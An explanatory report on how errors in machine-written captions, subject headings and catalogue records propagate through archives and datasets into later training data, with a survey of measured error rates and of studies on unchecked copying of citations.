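# How machine-generated annotation errors spread into later training data and archives

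## What are machine-generated annotations, and how do they reach later training data?

A machine-generated annotation is a label, caption or description that software writes about an item such as a photograph, a book or a protein sequence. It still counts as machine-generated if a person checks it afterwards. Museums, libraries and scientific databases now store these annotations in bulk, and AI developers collect material from the same places to train new models. One model's mistake can therefore end up in another model's training data.

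### The basic terms

An annotation can be as short as one word, such as the label "dog" that a phone's software gives a photo. Archives use labels too. *Attribution Type*, a cataloguing rule of the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), gives the example of Aaron Burr's pension application file, which carries the machine-made tags "Continental Army", "Jumel" and "Divorce". A caption describes what a picture shows in a sentence or so, such as "A brown dog asleep on a sofa". A catalogue description is a fuller, more formal record, like a library's entry for a novel, with its title, author, publisher, year and subject headings.

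Software now writes all of these in large numbers. NARA uses a language model to tag about two million digital records for its museum visitors, and is piloting software that drafts archival descriptions. The Cleveland Museum of Art set out to describe the main image of each of its more than 68,000 objects. Its staff wrote the first descriptions by hand and Google's Gemini model wrote the rest, according to the museum's *Making Art Accessible to All*. The National Gallery of Art in Washington has also put descriptions of all its primary images online, according to the conference programme of MCN (2026), a museum-technology association.

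In this report, "archive" means any lasting, reusable store of annotated items, such as a town library's online catalogue, a protein database, a public dataset or the web as a whole.

*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines training data as data used for training an AI system "through fitting its learnable parameters". Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For example, a mail filter can learn to recognise spam from e-mails that users have marked as spam.

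An annotation's provenance is the record of who or what made it, when, from what source and with what confidence. A pencilled note on the back of a family photograph, "Ruth at the lake, about 1962, Tom thinks", records both its source and his uncertainty. This definition is close to the one in *PROV-Overview* (2013), a guide from W3C, the web's main standards body, which describes provenance as information about the people, activities and things involved in producing a piece of data, used to judge how far to trust it. Archivists have long used the word for the origin, custody and ownership of whole collections, a sense included in InterPARES Trust's glossary entry for *provenance*. A photograph can have well-documented provenance in the archivists' sense even if the origin of its caption is unknown.

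### The path of one wrong caption

Suppose a county historical society in Nebraska owns a 1934 photograph of a white water tower beside a railway line. The society runs its collection through a captioning model, which captions the photograph "A lighthouse beside a railway line".

The error is easiest to stop here, before anyone else sees the caption. A volunteer who looked at the picture and the caption together would probably catch it, but a large collection has too many pictures for volunteers to check. The Cleveland museum uses an automatic check instead. Software turns the image and the text into two lists of numbers and computes their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Descriptions that score above a threshold go straight online, and staff review the rest. This check should catch a caption that belongs to another picture. It is less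 likely to catch the lighthouse error, because a tall white tower looks like a lighthouse and the checking software may make the same mistake.

The society then stores the caption in its catalogue, where it can also record that a model wrote it. The Cleveland Museum of Art records whether a person or a model wrote each description. Staff can overwrite machine text, but the museum's systems prevent machine text from overwriting what staff wrote. Visitors can report problems through a feedback form. American University Library labels every record that contains AI-generated metadata and invites corrections by e-mail. Such labels show later users which captions to check, though they don't correct errors like the one about the lighthouse.

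Next, a state digital library copies the society's record. Libraries routinely copy records to avoid describing the same book again, a practice called copy cataloguing. In The Met's *Think Globally, Catalog Locally*, the museum's cataloguing manager, William Blueher, explains that a librarian with a new book first searches for an existing record and imports it if there is one. The librarian has the book at hand and can check the record against it. York University Libraries' *Copy or Original Cataloguing?* tells staff to make sure that the two match, down to the edition and the ISBN. But libraries also harvest older records in large batches, which IFLA's *Libraries*, a guide from the international library federation, describes as common. With a batch of fifty thousand records, nobody can have every item at hand to check. If the state library's import also drops the field that marks the caption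 as machine-made, its copy will look the same as a caption written by a curator who knew the county.

Dataset builders usually take descriptions from archives through alt-text, the text behind a web image that screen-reading software speaks aloud to blind users. Museums such as Cleveland publish their machine-written descriptions as alt-text, and web-scale datasets consist largely of images paired with text of this kind. One of them, LAION-5B, holds 5.85 billion pairs, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). Its makers filtered the pairs with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match, so the lighthouse faces a check much like Cleveland's and may well pass again. Some source collections also contain machine captions from the start. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 103.8 million image-text pairs drawn from 2.9 billion. The dataset's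 sources included 14.6 million images with captions by an earlier model, BLIP2.

Many dataset builders now discard the archived text and have a model write a new caption. In *Public Domain 12M*, Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) took 23.1 million images from galleries, libraries, archives, museums and aggregators of their content, added others from Wikimedia Commons and the nature site iNaturalist, and kept 12.4 million. They had a captioning model describe each image from the picture alone because archived descriptions can contain personal information and vary in quality. *GPIC* (2026) does the same for 100 million images, and *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes a project that replaced 200 million captions.

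Re-captioning removes the society's incorrect "lighthouse" caption, but it would also remove a correct one, such as "Water tower on the Union Pacific line". A model would then have to infer the subject from the pixels again, and *Visual Generation in the New Era* warns that such models can invent details absent from the image. Old captions can also influence the new ones, because the captioning model learned from earlier image-text collections. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of provenance in language models, notes more generally that a model may pass bias from its training data into the data it generates.

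To stop errors from spreading, builders can check a sample of captions against the pictures and keep a record of where each annotation came from. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) kept such a record in *Institutional Books 1.0*, when they turned 983,004 digitised volumes from Harvard Library into a training dataset. They kept the library's catalogue data and marked the fields that their own software had generated. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) proposes that each document carry a pointer to its official correction, so that builders can drop, replace or flag the faulty version. Errors found after release need another mechanism. In the system that Meyer and colleagues built, any user can flag an item, which is then hidden until someone reviews it, and a changelog records what happened to it.

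Finally, a developer trains a new model on the dataset. Testing the model on pictures that people have carefully labelled could still expose the confusion before release, if those pictures include water towers. The lighthouse caption has slightly influenced the model's parameters during training, so correcting it in the society's catalogue doesn't change the finished model.

If the historical society later uses the new model to caption its next box of photographs, the result is a feedback loop, in which a model's stored annotations help train a later model. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* describes a loop of this kind, in which generated texts repeat an error and dataset builders then collect those texts. The paper presents this as a plausible consequence but did not measure it.

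### Random and systematic error

The lighthouse label might be an isolated mistake, or the model might label every white water tower a lighthouse. In the science of measurement, the standard terms for these two kinds of error are random and systematic. The JCGM, the international committee responsible for the field's vocabulary, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. Its average is generally assumed to be zero, so averaging repeated measurements reduces it. The JCGM defines systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably. Repeating the measurement does not remove it.

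Labels such as "lighthouse" and "silo" have no average, but their random errors cancel in the sense that the right word outnumbers each of the wrong ones. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) has adapted the idea to named categories, and its entry *systematic examination error* gives an example in which the right answer is "B". A first round of 29 examinations gives "B" 8 times, "C" 9 times, "D" 8 times and "E" 4 times. A second round gives "B" 16 times, "C" 9 times and "E" 4 times. "C" and "E" appear in both rounds, so they are the systematic error. "D" appears only in the first round, as a random error might. In that round "C" is more frequent than "B", so anyone who took the most frequent answer as the truth would have been misled.

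For a model in training, the pattern of the errors can matter more than their number. Take two invented archives of 20,000 photographs, each with 1,000 water towers:

| | Archive A | Archive B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all captions that are wrong | 20% | 5% |
| Pattern of the errors | scattered over all subjects | every water tower is a "lighthouse" |
| Captions of the 1,000 water towers | 800 right; 200 wrong, spread over 20 different words | 1,000 "lighthouse" |
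| Most frequent word for a water tower | "water tower", 800 to about 10 | "lighthouse", 1,000 to 0 |

Archive A has four times as many errors as archive B. But a model that learns the most frequent word for each kind of object would label water towers correctly if trained on archive A. If trained on archive B, it would call every water tower a "lighthouse", including towers that aren't in any archive.

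Comparing captions from several models helps catch errors only if the models make different mistakes. If three captioning models each err on 20 percent of pictures, independently, the chance that a majority is wrong about a given picture is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4 percent. With nine models, it falls to about 2 percent. If all the models make the same mistakes on the same pictures, it stays at 20 percent however many models are used. Finding the same caption in ten archives provides no more evidence than finding it in one if they all imported it from the same source.

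Machine errors probably tend to be systematic, because a captioning model applies the same parameters to every picture. If one model captions a whole collection, the same blind spots affect the captions throughout, whereas a group of human cataloguers would have different blind spots. Aubin and colleagues used four captioning models for MONET because relying on one tends to bias the captions as a whole, though models trained on overlapping web data may share some mistakes.

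Random errors still mislead a researcher who looks up a single photograph, and enough of them can obscure the right answer. Systematic errors are easier to correct once somebody knows about them. An archivist who learns of the lighthouse problem can search for every photograph labeled as a lighthouse in Nebraska and fix the labels in an afternoon, but no such search would find random errors.

### Two meanings of amplification

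People who say that errors amplify can mean that more records carry the same error, or that a larger share of annotations is wrong. A line of arithmetic keeps the two apart:

number of wrong records = number of records × share that are wrong

Copying a whole set of captions increases the number of errors but not the error rate. If an archive has 1,000 captions, 50 of them wrong, and a second archive copies them all, there are now 2,000 captions and 100 wrong ones, so the error rate is still 5 percent. Training a model on those captions can change the rate. If the model then captions 1,000 new photographs and gets 80 wrong, the error rate among the new captions is 8 percent.

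The number of wrong captions can rise while their share falls. A better model that errs on only 2 percent of pictures still adds 200,000 wrong captions if it captions ten million. Copying can also raise the share of wrong records among all copies without any training, for example if the lighthouse picture is popular and a hundred sites reproduce it with its wrong caption. Removing duplicates can lower that share by reducing the hundred copies to one, but it doesn't correct the remaining caption. A growing number of errors therefore doesn't by itself show that models are getting worse.

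### What older archives can contribute

Bulk machine captioning is only a few years old, and copying on the web is poorly recorded. People have copied scholarly citations, library catalogue records and protein database entries for decades, and much of that copying can be traced. If a misprinted page number in a reference turns up again in later papers, their authors very likely copied the reference from somewhere instead of taking it from the original. Shared catalogue records commonly carry codes for the libraries that created and changed them. Protein databases keep dated versions of their entries, and they have long assigned functions to new sequences by their similarity to sequences already on file, much as a captioning model labels a new picture.

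The analogy with citations is weakest at the last step of the path, where a trained model can extend a mistake to items that nobody had annotated before. A copied misprint stays attached to one reference. Protein databases are a closer match, because transferring a function from one sequence to another is also a kind of generalisation. Re-captioning has no good counterpart among citations either, since scholars do not routinely discard all their references and have a machine generate new ones.

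Some annotations are also harder to check than others. Anyone can see from a photograph that a water tower is not a lighthouse, or look up a page number in a journal, but confirming what a protein does may take a laboratory experiment. Captions should therefore be more reliable than protein entries if people check them, but people have little time to check each picture in a dataset of 100 million.

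## How often are machine-written labels, captions and catalogue descriptions wrong?

Published error rates range from about 1 percent for the easiest catalogue fields to well over half for subject headings. Software usually copies a title correctly from a title page, but when it has to decide what a book is about and express that in a library's official vocabulary, its headings usually don't match the librarian's. Captions fall in between, with recent models making a mistake in roughly one sentence in fourteen.

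These figures are hard to compare because some researchers count wrong fields or sentences, while others reject a whole caption for one wrong detail. They also go out of date quickly. The newest captioning model measured here dates from November 2025, and later models probably make fewer mistakes.

### The Library of Congress experiments

The Library of Congress has tested automatic cataloguing since August 2022 because it has a large backlog of ebooks without records. According to the library's interview with the project's two leaders, *Could Artificial Intelligence Help Catalog Thousands of Digital Library Books?* (2024), the team first ran five open-source models on about 23,000 ebooks, mostly in English. It compared the output with the records cataloguers had already written for the same books.

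The library set a quality threshold of 95 percent for F1, a measure that combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that the model found. If a cataloguer gives a book three subject headings and a model proposes four, two of which match, the model's precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 57 percent.

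The library's own control number was the only field to pass the threshold. Annif, a subject-indexing program from the National Library of Finland, reached 35 percent on subjects. Large language models reached 90 percent on some fields, but only 26 percent when predicting the subject headings that cataloguers had chosen.

The second phase, in 2023 and 2024, was closer to real cataloguing because models had to read an entire ebook and fill in a full record in MARC, the standard format for library records. The Library of Congress' *Toward Piloting Computational Description* explains that the team trained a model from the French company Mistral on 1,570 records and tested it on 400 others. The team counted a prediction as accurate only if it matched the cataloguer's entry exactly, so a difference in punctuation alone could count as an error. Accuracy was about 80 percent or more for most fields.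 For subjects, *Exploring Computational Descriptions for Metadata Creation for E-Books* (Schumann, Kühler and Mergel, 2026) reports about 50 percent.

The library's summaries of the two phases differ somewhat. The Library of Congress project page, *Exploring Computational Description*, gives about 85 percent for identifiers, authors and titles, and 50 percent or less for subjects, genres and dates. In August 2025 the project's leaders reported up to 99 percent for title and author and below 50 percent for subject and genre (abstract of Saccucci and Potter 2025, *Results of AI Experimentation for Cataloging at the Library of Congress*). "Up to" suggests that 99 percent was the best result, not the typical one. Saccucci and Potter concluded that the models weren't yet good enough for full automation.

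Even the good scores may overstate the models' accuracy. About 13,000 of the first 23,000 ebooks came through a programme in which the library catalogues books before publication, and publishers usually print the resulting record inside the book. A model that finds this record can copy the answer, so accuracy could be lower for books without one. The Library of Congress team listed this as an open question, along with whether the catalogue records were already in the models' training data.

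Subjects are hard to assign partly because the library's cataloguers have about 450,000 to choose from. Half of the subject terms in the first set of ebooks appeared only once, which gave the models little to learn from. But a short list doesn't solve the problem. Singapore's National Library Board had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, choose among just 17 subject labels for 6,271 abstracts. Its F1 score against labels chosen by people was 56 percent, according to *AI and automation in metadata at NLB* (2025), slides from a Library Association of Singapore event. A smaller network built for the task scored 65 percent.

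How much error a library can accept depends on the material. One interviewee told Schumann and colleagues that many mistakes may be tolerable in records for items that nobody would otherwise have catalogued. When the library is the only authoritative source, its reputation depends on getting the record right.

### How often do human cataloguers agree?

A score of 50 percent on subjects means that half of the model's headings differ from what one cataloguer chose. Those headings aren't necessarily wrong, since another cataloguer might also have chosen differently.

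The best evidence on this comes from *LCSHBench* (Tang, 2026), a public test of subject cataloguing. Tang compared the headings that Harvard, Columbia and Princeton gave the same 465,187 books. All three libraries used the Library of Congress Subject Headings, in which a cataloguer starts with a main term and can add subdivisions for place, period or form. The three sets of headings were identical for only 39.4 percent of the books, but for 93.3 percent, all three libraries had at least one main term in common, ignoring subdivisions.

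Exact matching overstates error because professional cataloguers can choose different headings for the same book. For example, one library might file a book under "Railroads—Nebraska—History" and another under "Railroads—Nebraska". If the first heading is the reference answer, a model that proposed the second would be marked wrong, even though a professional had chosen it.

Concept matching can understate the error rate. For example, "Railroads—Nebraska" and "Railroads—Japan" share a main term, but the first heading would be little use to a reader looking for books on Japan. The real error rate should lie between the two measures.

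Disagreement among people explains only part of the machines' low scores, according to a rough comparison based on Tang's figures. For at least half of the books, at least half of all the different headings the three libraries assigned appeared in exactly the same form at all three. If two libraries' headings overlap that much, scoring one against the other gives an F1 of at least 67 percent. The same calculation for concepts gives about 92 percent. A language model that Tang tested, deepseek-chat, scored 16 percent on exact headings and 38 percent on concepts.

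The model had a harder task than the cataloguers. It was given only details such as the title, author and summary, and its test set of 2,002 books was deliberately multilingual. The answer key also combined the headings from all the libraries, so a model that matched one library's headings perfectly could still lose points. These differences make the size of the gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

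Copying could also make the human figures look better than they are, since libraries that import the same record will agree. Tang repeated the comparison for the 67,624 books whose three records came from three different cataloguing agencies, identified by a code in each record. The share with a common concept was 76.9 percent, against 81.4 percent without the restriction. Tang doesn't explain why the unrestricted figure is 81.4 percent and not 93.3 percent, so the drop is more informative than either level. The drop of 4.5 points suggests that most of the agreement doesn't come from copying. Different codes don't fully rule out copying, though, because a cataloguer can consult another library's headings before writing a new record.

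### Records written by chatbots

Small archives rarely have the money to train their own models, but anyone can upload a scan to a chatbot. In *'Appears to be about'*, Wise, Fenlon and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 140 items from the history collection of 4-H, an American youth organisation. They asked the free version of ChatGPT-4o for records in Dublin Core, a simple format with 15 elements such as title, creator and date. They kept their prompts informal to imitate volunteers without technical training.

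Five coders divided up the records and compared each one with the original item, and a second coder reviewed 40 of the records. On average, 69.55 percent of the elements were accurate, so about four of the 14 elements in a typical record were wrong.

The coders checked ChatGPT's answers against the item itself, so a correct answer wasn't marked wrong for being worded differently from a librarian's. But vague answers could also count as correct. ChatGPT gave the creator of one set of minutes as "4-H Subcommittee", although the document named a person. The 30 percent error rate therefore excludes some records that were accurate but not very useful.

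ChatGPT was usually right when it marked an element as unknown, but it often guessed instead. Records without any "unknown" entries were no more accurate than the others.

Newer chatbots seem to guess less when cataloguing. *Are AI Models Getting Better at Cataloging?* (Han, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini on scanned pages from seven publications, including a children's novel, a book in Punjabi and a serial, and repeated the test eight months later, after all four had been updated. In the second round, the chatbots copied text more accurately and generally wrote "Not Available" where they had previously invented information. They still had trouble with subject headings and with the web identifiers that link an author's name to that person's official record.

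Han gives no percentages, and seven publications are too few to estimate an error rate, so the study is better evidence of which problems are fading. It also suggests that advice on prompts soon goes out of date. *Generative AI Meets Cataloging Practice* (Heng, Lampron and Han, 2026) found that detailed cataloguing instructions improved the records of the same four chatbots, but in Han's second round detailed prompts no longer had an advantage.

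### Errors in captions

A caption can be mostly right and still contain a mistake, so the error rate depends heavily on whether researchers count captions or sentences.

In *FarSLIP*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) used InternVL3, an open model from 2025, to write a short and a long caption for each of about 200,000 aerial images, then checked 200 random samples by hand. A caption failed if it contained even one inaccurate or unnatural phrase. In the sample, 12 percent of the short captions and 20 percent of the long ones failed. Given the sample size, the true error rates could plausibly be 8 to 17 percent for short captions and 15 to 26 percent for long ones.

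Li and colleagues also gave InternVL3 a list of the objects in each image and their positions, which most captioning models don't get. Miscounting was still the most common error.

In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) had ten models describe everyday photographs and other web images. Human annotators checked the descriptions sentence by sentence, marking a sentence as incorrect if any part of it misdescribed the picture. The researchers left out sentences that nobody could judge, such as those about smells. Human labels also contain errors, including those in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, but a recheck of 539 sentences found that 97 percent of the annotators' labels were right.

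The table shows six of the models. The last column gives a rough estimate of how many captions would contain at least one wrong sentence if errors occurred independently.

| Captioning model | Released | Wrong sentences | Sentences per caption | Captions with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT captioner | November 2023 | 26.6% | 8.8 | 93% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | January 2024 | 19.1% | 6.9 | 77% |
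| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 8.2% | 6.4 | 42% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 14.8% | 7.4 | 69% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.5% | 4.5 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 7.6% | 5.0 | 33% |

Errors probably cluster in difficult pictures, so the true figures in the last column are likely lower than those shown. Still, a model that gets more than 90 percent of its sentences right can make a mistake in a quarter of its captions. GPT-5 does better in that column partly because it writes shorter captions.

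The first sentence of a caption is the least likely to contain an error, perhaps because it usually gives a general overview. Errors are most common in the second to fourth sentences, where models add details, and become less common after the sixth. Many models most often make mistakes about attributes such as colour and texture. An archive that kept only the first sentence would lose detail but avoid many of the mistakes.

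Most of the models also did worse on illustrations and on images containing text than on buildings and scenery. Archives hold many posters, maps and letters, so their error rates may be higher than those in the table.

### How well does software detect caption errors?

Saito and colleagues also asked models to score each sentence from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted the picture. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen correct sentence higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50 percent. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with an average of 79.8 percent, followed by GPT-5 with 77.9 percent.

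TripletCLIP, a version of the CLIP model that dataset builders use to filter captions, averaged only 52.0. Such a filter would probably miss most wrong colours and miscounts of people.

Better captioning models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are harder to find. GPT-5 scored 85.4 at finding errors in captions from the old ShareGPT model and 60.4 on those from Gemini 3 Pro.

Models are also poor at finding their own mistakes. Llama 4 Scout scored 59.9 at finding errors in its own captions, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0 on the same captions, so the errors were detectable. Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.2 on its own captions, but this is weaker evidence that models miss their own errors, because no other detector scored above 62.2 on them. An archive that uses software to check its captions should at least use a different model from the one that wrote them.

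Imperfect error detectors can still improve a dataset if its builders discard a lot of the data. When Saito and colleagues kept only the 20 percent of GPT-4o's sentences that Llama 4 Scout scored highest, the share of wrong sentences fell from 8.2 to 5.0 percent.

### Which errors are systematic?

None of these studies set out to separate systematic errors from random ones, but some of the mistakes show clear patterns. Dobreski and Hastings (2025), in *AI Chatbots and Subject Cataloging*, gave three free chatbots 98 exercises from a cataloguing textbook in May 2024. Fifty of the exercises asked for a subject heading. The chatbots are now old, so the kinds of error are more informative than the totals:

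| Errors in 50 subject-heading exercises | ChatGPT 3.5 | Copilot | Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incorrect answers | 23 | 45 | 33 |
| Heading does not exist | 5 | 26 | 19 |
| Necessary subdivision missing | 11 | 15 | 0 |
| Heading too narrow | 3 | 1 | 8 |

ChatGPT tended to leave out subdivisions. It gave "Butterflies" for a book on the naming of butterflies, where the textbook had "Butterflies—Nomenclature". Gemini tended to add subdivisions, and gave "Butterflies—Nomenclature—History" for the same book. This pattern suggests the errors weren't random, since each chatbot should then have erred in both directions.

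All three chatbots tended to err on the general side when they assigned Dewey Decimal numbers, the codes that many libraries use to shelve books by subject. They chose a number that was too general 27 times and one that was too specific only twice. A model trained on such records could learn the same bias, and comparing the three chatbots' answers wouldn't reliably reveal it.

Invalid headings also appear in other tests. *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Cataloging* (2025) reports unauthorised terms and wrongly assembled headings from ChatGPT and Copilot, and reviewers at the Library of Congress found subdivisions in the wrong order. Such headings can look convincing, but software can check them against the official list. Tang and Jiang (2025) explore this check in *Better Recommendations*. A valid heading or number on the wrong book is harder to catch. For example, Copilot gave HE355, the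 Library of Congress number for traffic engineering, to books on railroads, masonry and investment planning.

Wrong counts are probably a systematic error in captions. They were the most common mistake in Li and colleagues' aerial captions, and Saito and colleagues found that detectors were especially weak on numbers and on which way something faces. If captioning models and detectors share a weakness, filtering will remove other errors first and leave these.

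Invented objects may also recur across similar scenes. When Saito and colleagues paired each sentence with a random picture, a large Llama 4 model assigned higher probability to the incorrect sentences than to the correct ones. This suggests that captioning models sometimes write what is usual in a description instead of what is in the picture, for example by adding a train to an empty railway line.

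In the 4-H records, ChatGPT often took an item's date from its filename, which sometimes gave the date of the scan. That error always makes old documents look newer, so it wouldn't average out over a collection. But Wise and colleagues could find no pattern in when ChatGPT used the filename. ChatGPT also assigned items to plausible but invented collections, and named "Arthur Young" as the author of a brochure, when this was part of a production company's name on a videotape.

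In one case ChatGPT made up a transcription of a document and then wrote a catalogue record from it. The record matched the transcription, so only someone who checked the original could have discovered that both were wrong.

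## How often are references and catalogue records copied without being checked?

Physicists seem to copy most of their references from other papers' reference lists. When libraries import a catalogue record containing a typo, they leave the typo uncorrected about two-thirds of the time. Both findings date from the early 2000s and concern human mistakes, but a wrong machine-written caption or subject heading spreads the same way when someone reuses it without checking it against the picture or book.

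Unchecked copying is hard to observe because a copied reference looks the same as one the author checked, unless it repeats somebody else's mistake.

### How misprints reveal copying

Physicists usually identify a paper by its journal, volume, first page and year. A 1973 paper by J. M. Kosterlitz and D. J. Thouless, for example, is "J. Phys. C 6, 1181 (1973)". In *Read before you cite!* (2002), Simkin and Roychowdhury examined citations of this paper in a database from the Institute for Scientific Information. About 4,300 papers cited it, and 196 of them had a misprint in the volume, page or year. But there were only 45 different misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times.

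Simkin and Roychowdhury reasoned that two authors will seldom make the same misprint independently. If so, only the first author to make each misprint could have got it from anywhere but another reference list, and the remaining 151 authors copied. The researchers gave the 45 first authors the benefit of the doubt and assumed that they had looked up the original. The share of citing authors who looked it up, R, is then the number of distinct misprints, D, divided by the total number of misprints, T:

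R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 23%

*Stochastic modeling of citation slips* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2005) repeated the count for twelve well-known physics papers, including this one. R ranged from 12 to 58 percent and averaged 27 percent when all the misprints were pooled (248 distinct ones out of 914). Weighting the papers equally raises the average to 35 percent, because the paper with the most misprints also had the lowest R.

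In the same counts, copying more than tripled the error rate. The twelve papers had a total of 17,879 citations. New misprints appeared in only 1.4 percent of these, but 5.1 percent had a misprint of some kind, new or copied. Redner (2005), in *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review*, reports that 5 to 10 percent of citations were apparently erroneous for a family of physics journals.

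### Could identical misprints have another cause?

In 2002, Simkin and Roychowdhury put the chance of accidentally repeating someone else's misprint of a four-digit page number, with one digit wrong, at one in 10,000. That is much too low, since there are only 36 ways to get exactly one digit of a four-digit number wrong.

Simkin and Roychowdhury's later argument is safer. About two thirds of the distinct misprints were simple slips, such as a wrong digit, a missing or extra digit, or two neighbouring digits in the wrong order. A typical reference allows more than fifty such slips. If a particular slip had a one-in-fifty chance, it would account for about four of the 196 misprints, not the 78 observed. To explain the 78 without copying, a single slip would have to make up 40 percent of all misprints. They considered this extremely unlikely, though they agreed that somebody should measure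 how common each kind of slip is.

The error was page 118 instead of 1181, and some of the 78 cases may have come from the database itself. Stegmann (2002), in a mailing-list reply with the same title as the paper, *Read before you cite!*, checked five of the articles that ISI listed with page 118. Two had the wrong page, but three had the correct one, so ISI must have introduced the error in those three during processing. Stegmann accepted that authors often cite papers they haven't read, but thought the equations probably needed changing. Burrell (2002), in a reply with the same title, agreed that researchers should explain odd data points before relying on a model.

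Simkin and Roychowdhury later compared 88 supposedly misprinted citations with the articles themselves. Seventy-two had the misprint and 16 were essentially correct. They were willing to accept this 18 percent discrepancy as noise. It is far below Stegmann's three in five, but five articles are too few for a reliable rate, and one misprint could be more affected than others. The estimate doesn't depend heavily on the 78 doubtful citations. Without them, there would be 44 distinct misprints out of 118, which gives an R of 37 percent.

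Authors can also repeat their own misprints from one paper to the next. Simkin and Roychowdhury found that 39 of the 196 misprints were repeats in papers that shared an author with an earlier one. Leaving these out raises R from 23 to 29 percent. Each of these corrections lowers the estimated rate of copying somewhat, but none brings it below half.

### From misprints to all references

The simple formula can also err in the other direction. It counts the 45 people who introduced a misprint as having consulted the original, but some of them probably mistyped a correct reference they were copying.

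In *An introduction to the theory of citing* (2006), Simkin and Roychowdhury avoid this assumption by counting how many times each misprint was copied. Suppose that 100 authors cite a paper, and 20 look it up while 80 copy the reference. There are then four copies, including copies of copies, for every looked-up reference. Misprinted references should be copied at the same rate as correct ones, since people who copy don't notice the difference. For the 1973 paper, 45 misprints were copied a total of 151 times, or about 3.4 times each. If correct references were copied as often, the share that authors looked up is 1/(1 + 3.4), which is again 23 percent.

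This argument also largely answers a reader's objection in Slashdot's *Scientists Don't Read the Papers They Cite*, a discussion of the 2002 paper. The reader objected that authors who look up their sources may also type more carefully, so careless authors would be over-represented among the misprints. But the number of times a misprint is copied doesn't depend on whether a careful or a careless author first made it.

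Simkin and Roychowdhury's full model adds misprints that people make while copying. Each new author finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the original. With probability R the author consults the original, and otherwise copies the reference as it stands. In both cases the author makes a new misprint with a small probability, about 1 percent for the 1973 paper. If N is the total number of citations, the model gives:

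R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D)

For the 1973 paper this is 0.23 × 4,105/4,256, or 22 percent, so the correction is small.

A larger one comes from the early history of a paper. The formula assumes that the share of misprinted references has stabilised, but the first authors to cite a paper have no misprints to copy, and the share may not have reached its long-run level even after thousands of citations. If it hasn't, more copying is needed to produce the misprints that the researchers counted, so the estimate of R falls.

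Simkin and Roychowdhury also simulated the process. They scattered the 45 new misprints at random among the citations and let the other simulated authors look up the reference or copy it. They ran the simulation a million times for each of several values of R, from 0 to 0.9, and recorded how often it produced exactly 196 misprints in total. Values of R that produced this total more often are more probable.

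| Method | R for the 1973 paper | Range over the twelve papers |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct misprints divided by all misprints | 23% | 12–58% |
| Correction for misprints made while copying | 22% | 11–58% |
| Correction for the early citations | 17% | 17–57% (no solution for one paper) |
| Simulation | 15% | 10–49% |

If R is the same for all twelve papers, the simulations give a median of 18 percent and a 95 percent probability that R is below 34 percent. From this Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that about 20 percent of authors consult the original and that 70 to 90 percent of citations are copies. The differences between the twelve papers were no larger than chance would produce if R were 20 percent for all of them, but a test on only twelve papers could easily miss real differences.

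These figures apply to famous papers, because only those have enough misprints to study. In the model, R is the chance that authors consult a paper after finding it in someone else's reference list, but they can also find it directly. The direct route makes almost no difference for a paper with thousands of citations, but for a paper with ten, about four of the ten citing authors would have consulted it. Averaged over citations of papers in *Physical Review D*, a particle-physics journal, the estimated share who consulted the paper is 33 percent, so about two thirds of references to ordinary papers would be copies.

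A much larger set of misprints gives a similar result. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) correct their earlier count of more than 24,000 papers in a dataset of citations to *Physical Review D*. Of these, 5,735 were misprinted references that the dataset listed as separate papers, with 17,382 citations between them. Each distinct misprint therefore appeared three times on average, and the simple formula gives an R of 33 percent. The exact match with the model's figure may be partly luck, because the formula is less accurate for papers with few citations.

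### Does copying a reference mean not reading the paper?

The 2002 paper became known for the claim that scientists don't read what they cite. In a *New Scientist* article, *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters*, Muir (2002) wrote that most scientists don't bother to read the original. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for copying, because Simkin and Roychowdhury counted as a "reader" anyone who had consulted the original or another trusted source, such as a well-checked database, when compiling the reference list. By this definition, someone who took the page number from such a database without opening the paper would be a reader, while someone who had studied the paper for years but copied its page number from a colleague would not.

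The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't strictly prove that people who copy a reference haven't read the paper, but they thought it was the most natural assumption. They argued that before the internet, typing a reference from the original took hardly more effort than copying it from elsewhere, and that anyone who tried to find the paper using a misprinted reference would probably notice the mistake. The second argument is stronger, but it doesn't apply to authors who already had the paper or had read it years before. A commenter on the discussion site MetaFilter (2002) said that when authors need to cite a paper they have already read, copying someone else's reference is quicker.

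A later survey suggests that this may be common with famous papers. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 researchers about two references each from papers they had published in 2015. They said that 54 percent of the references had little or no influence on their work. But they knew highly cited papers better than obscure ones and were more likely to call them important. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence rose from 6.2 percent for a paper with one citation to 15.6 percent for a paper with 1,000. The twelve papers in the misprint study had between about 400 and 4,300 citations each, so they are among the papers that citing authors are most likely to have read.

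The survey relies on researchers' own accounts, and few will readily admit to citing a paper they barely know. It also didn't ask where they got the page numbers. Its results are therefore compatible with a high rate of copying. Reading the paper does little to stop errors from spreading, because a physicist who knows it well still passes on a misprint by copying a misprinted reference from an existing list.

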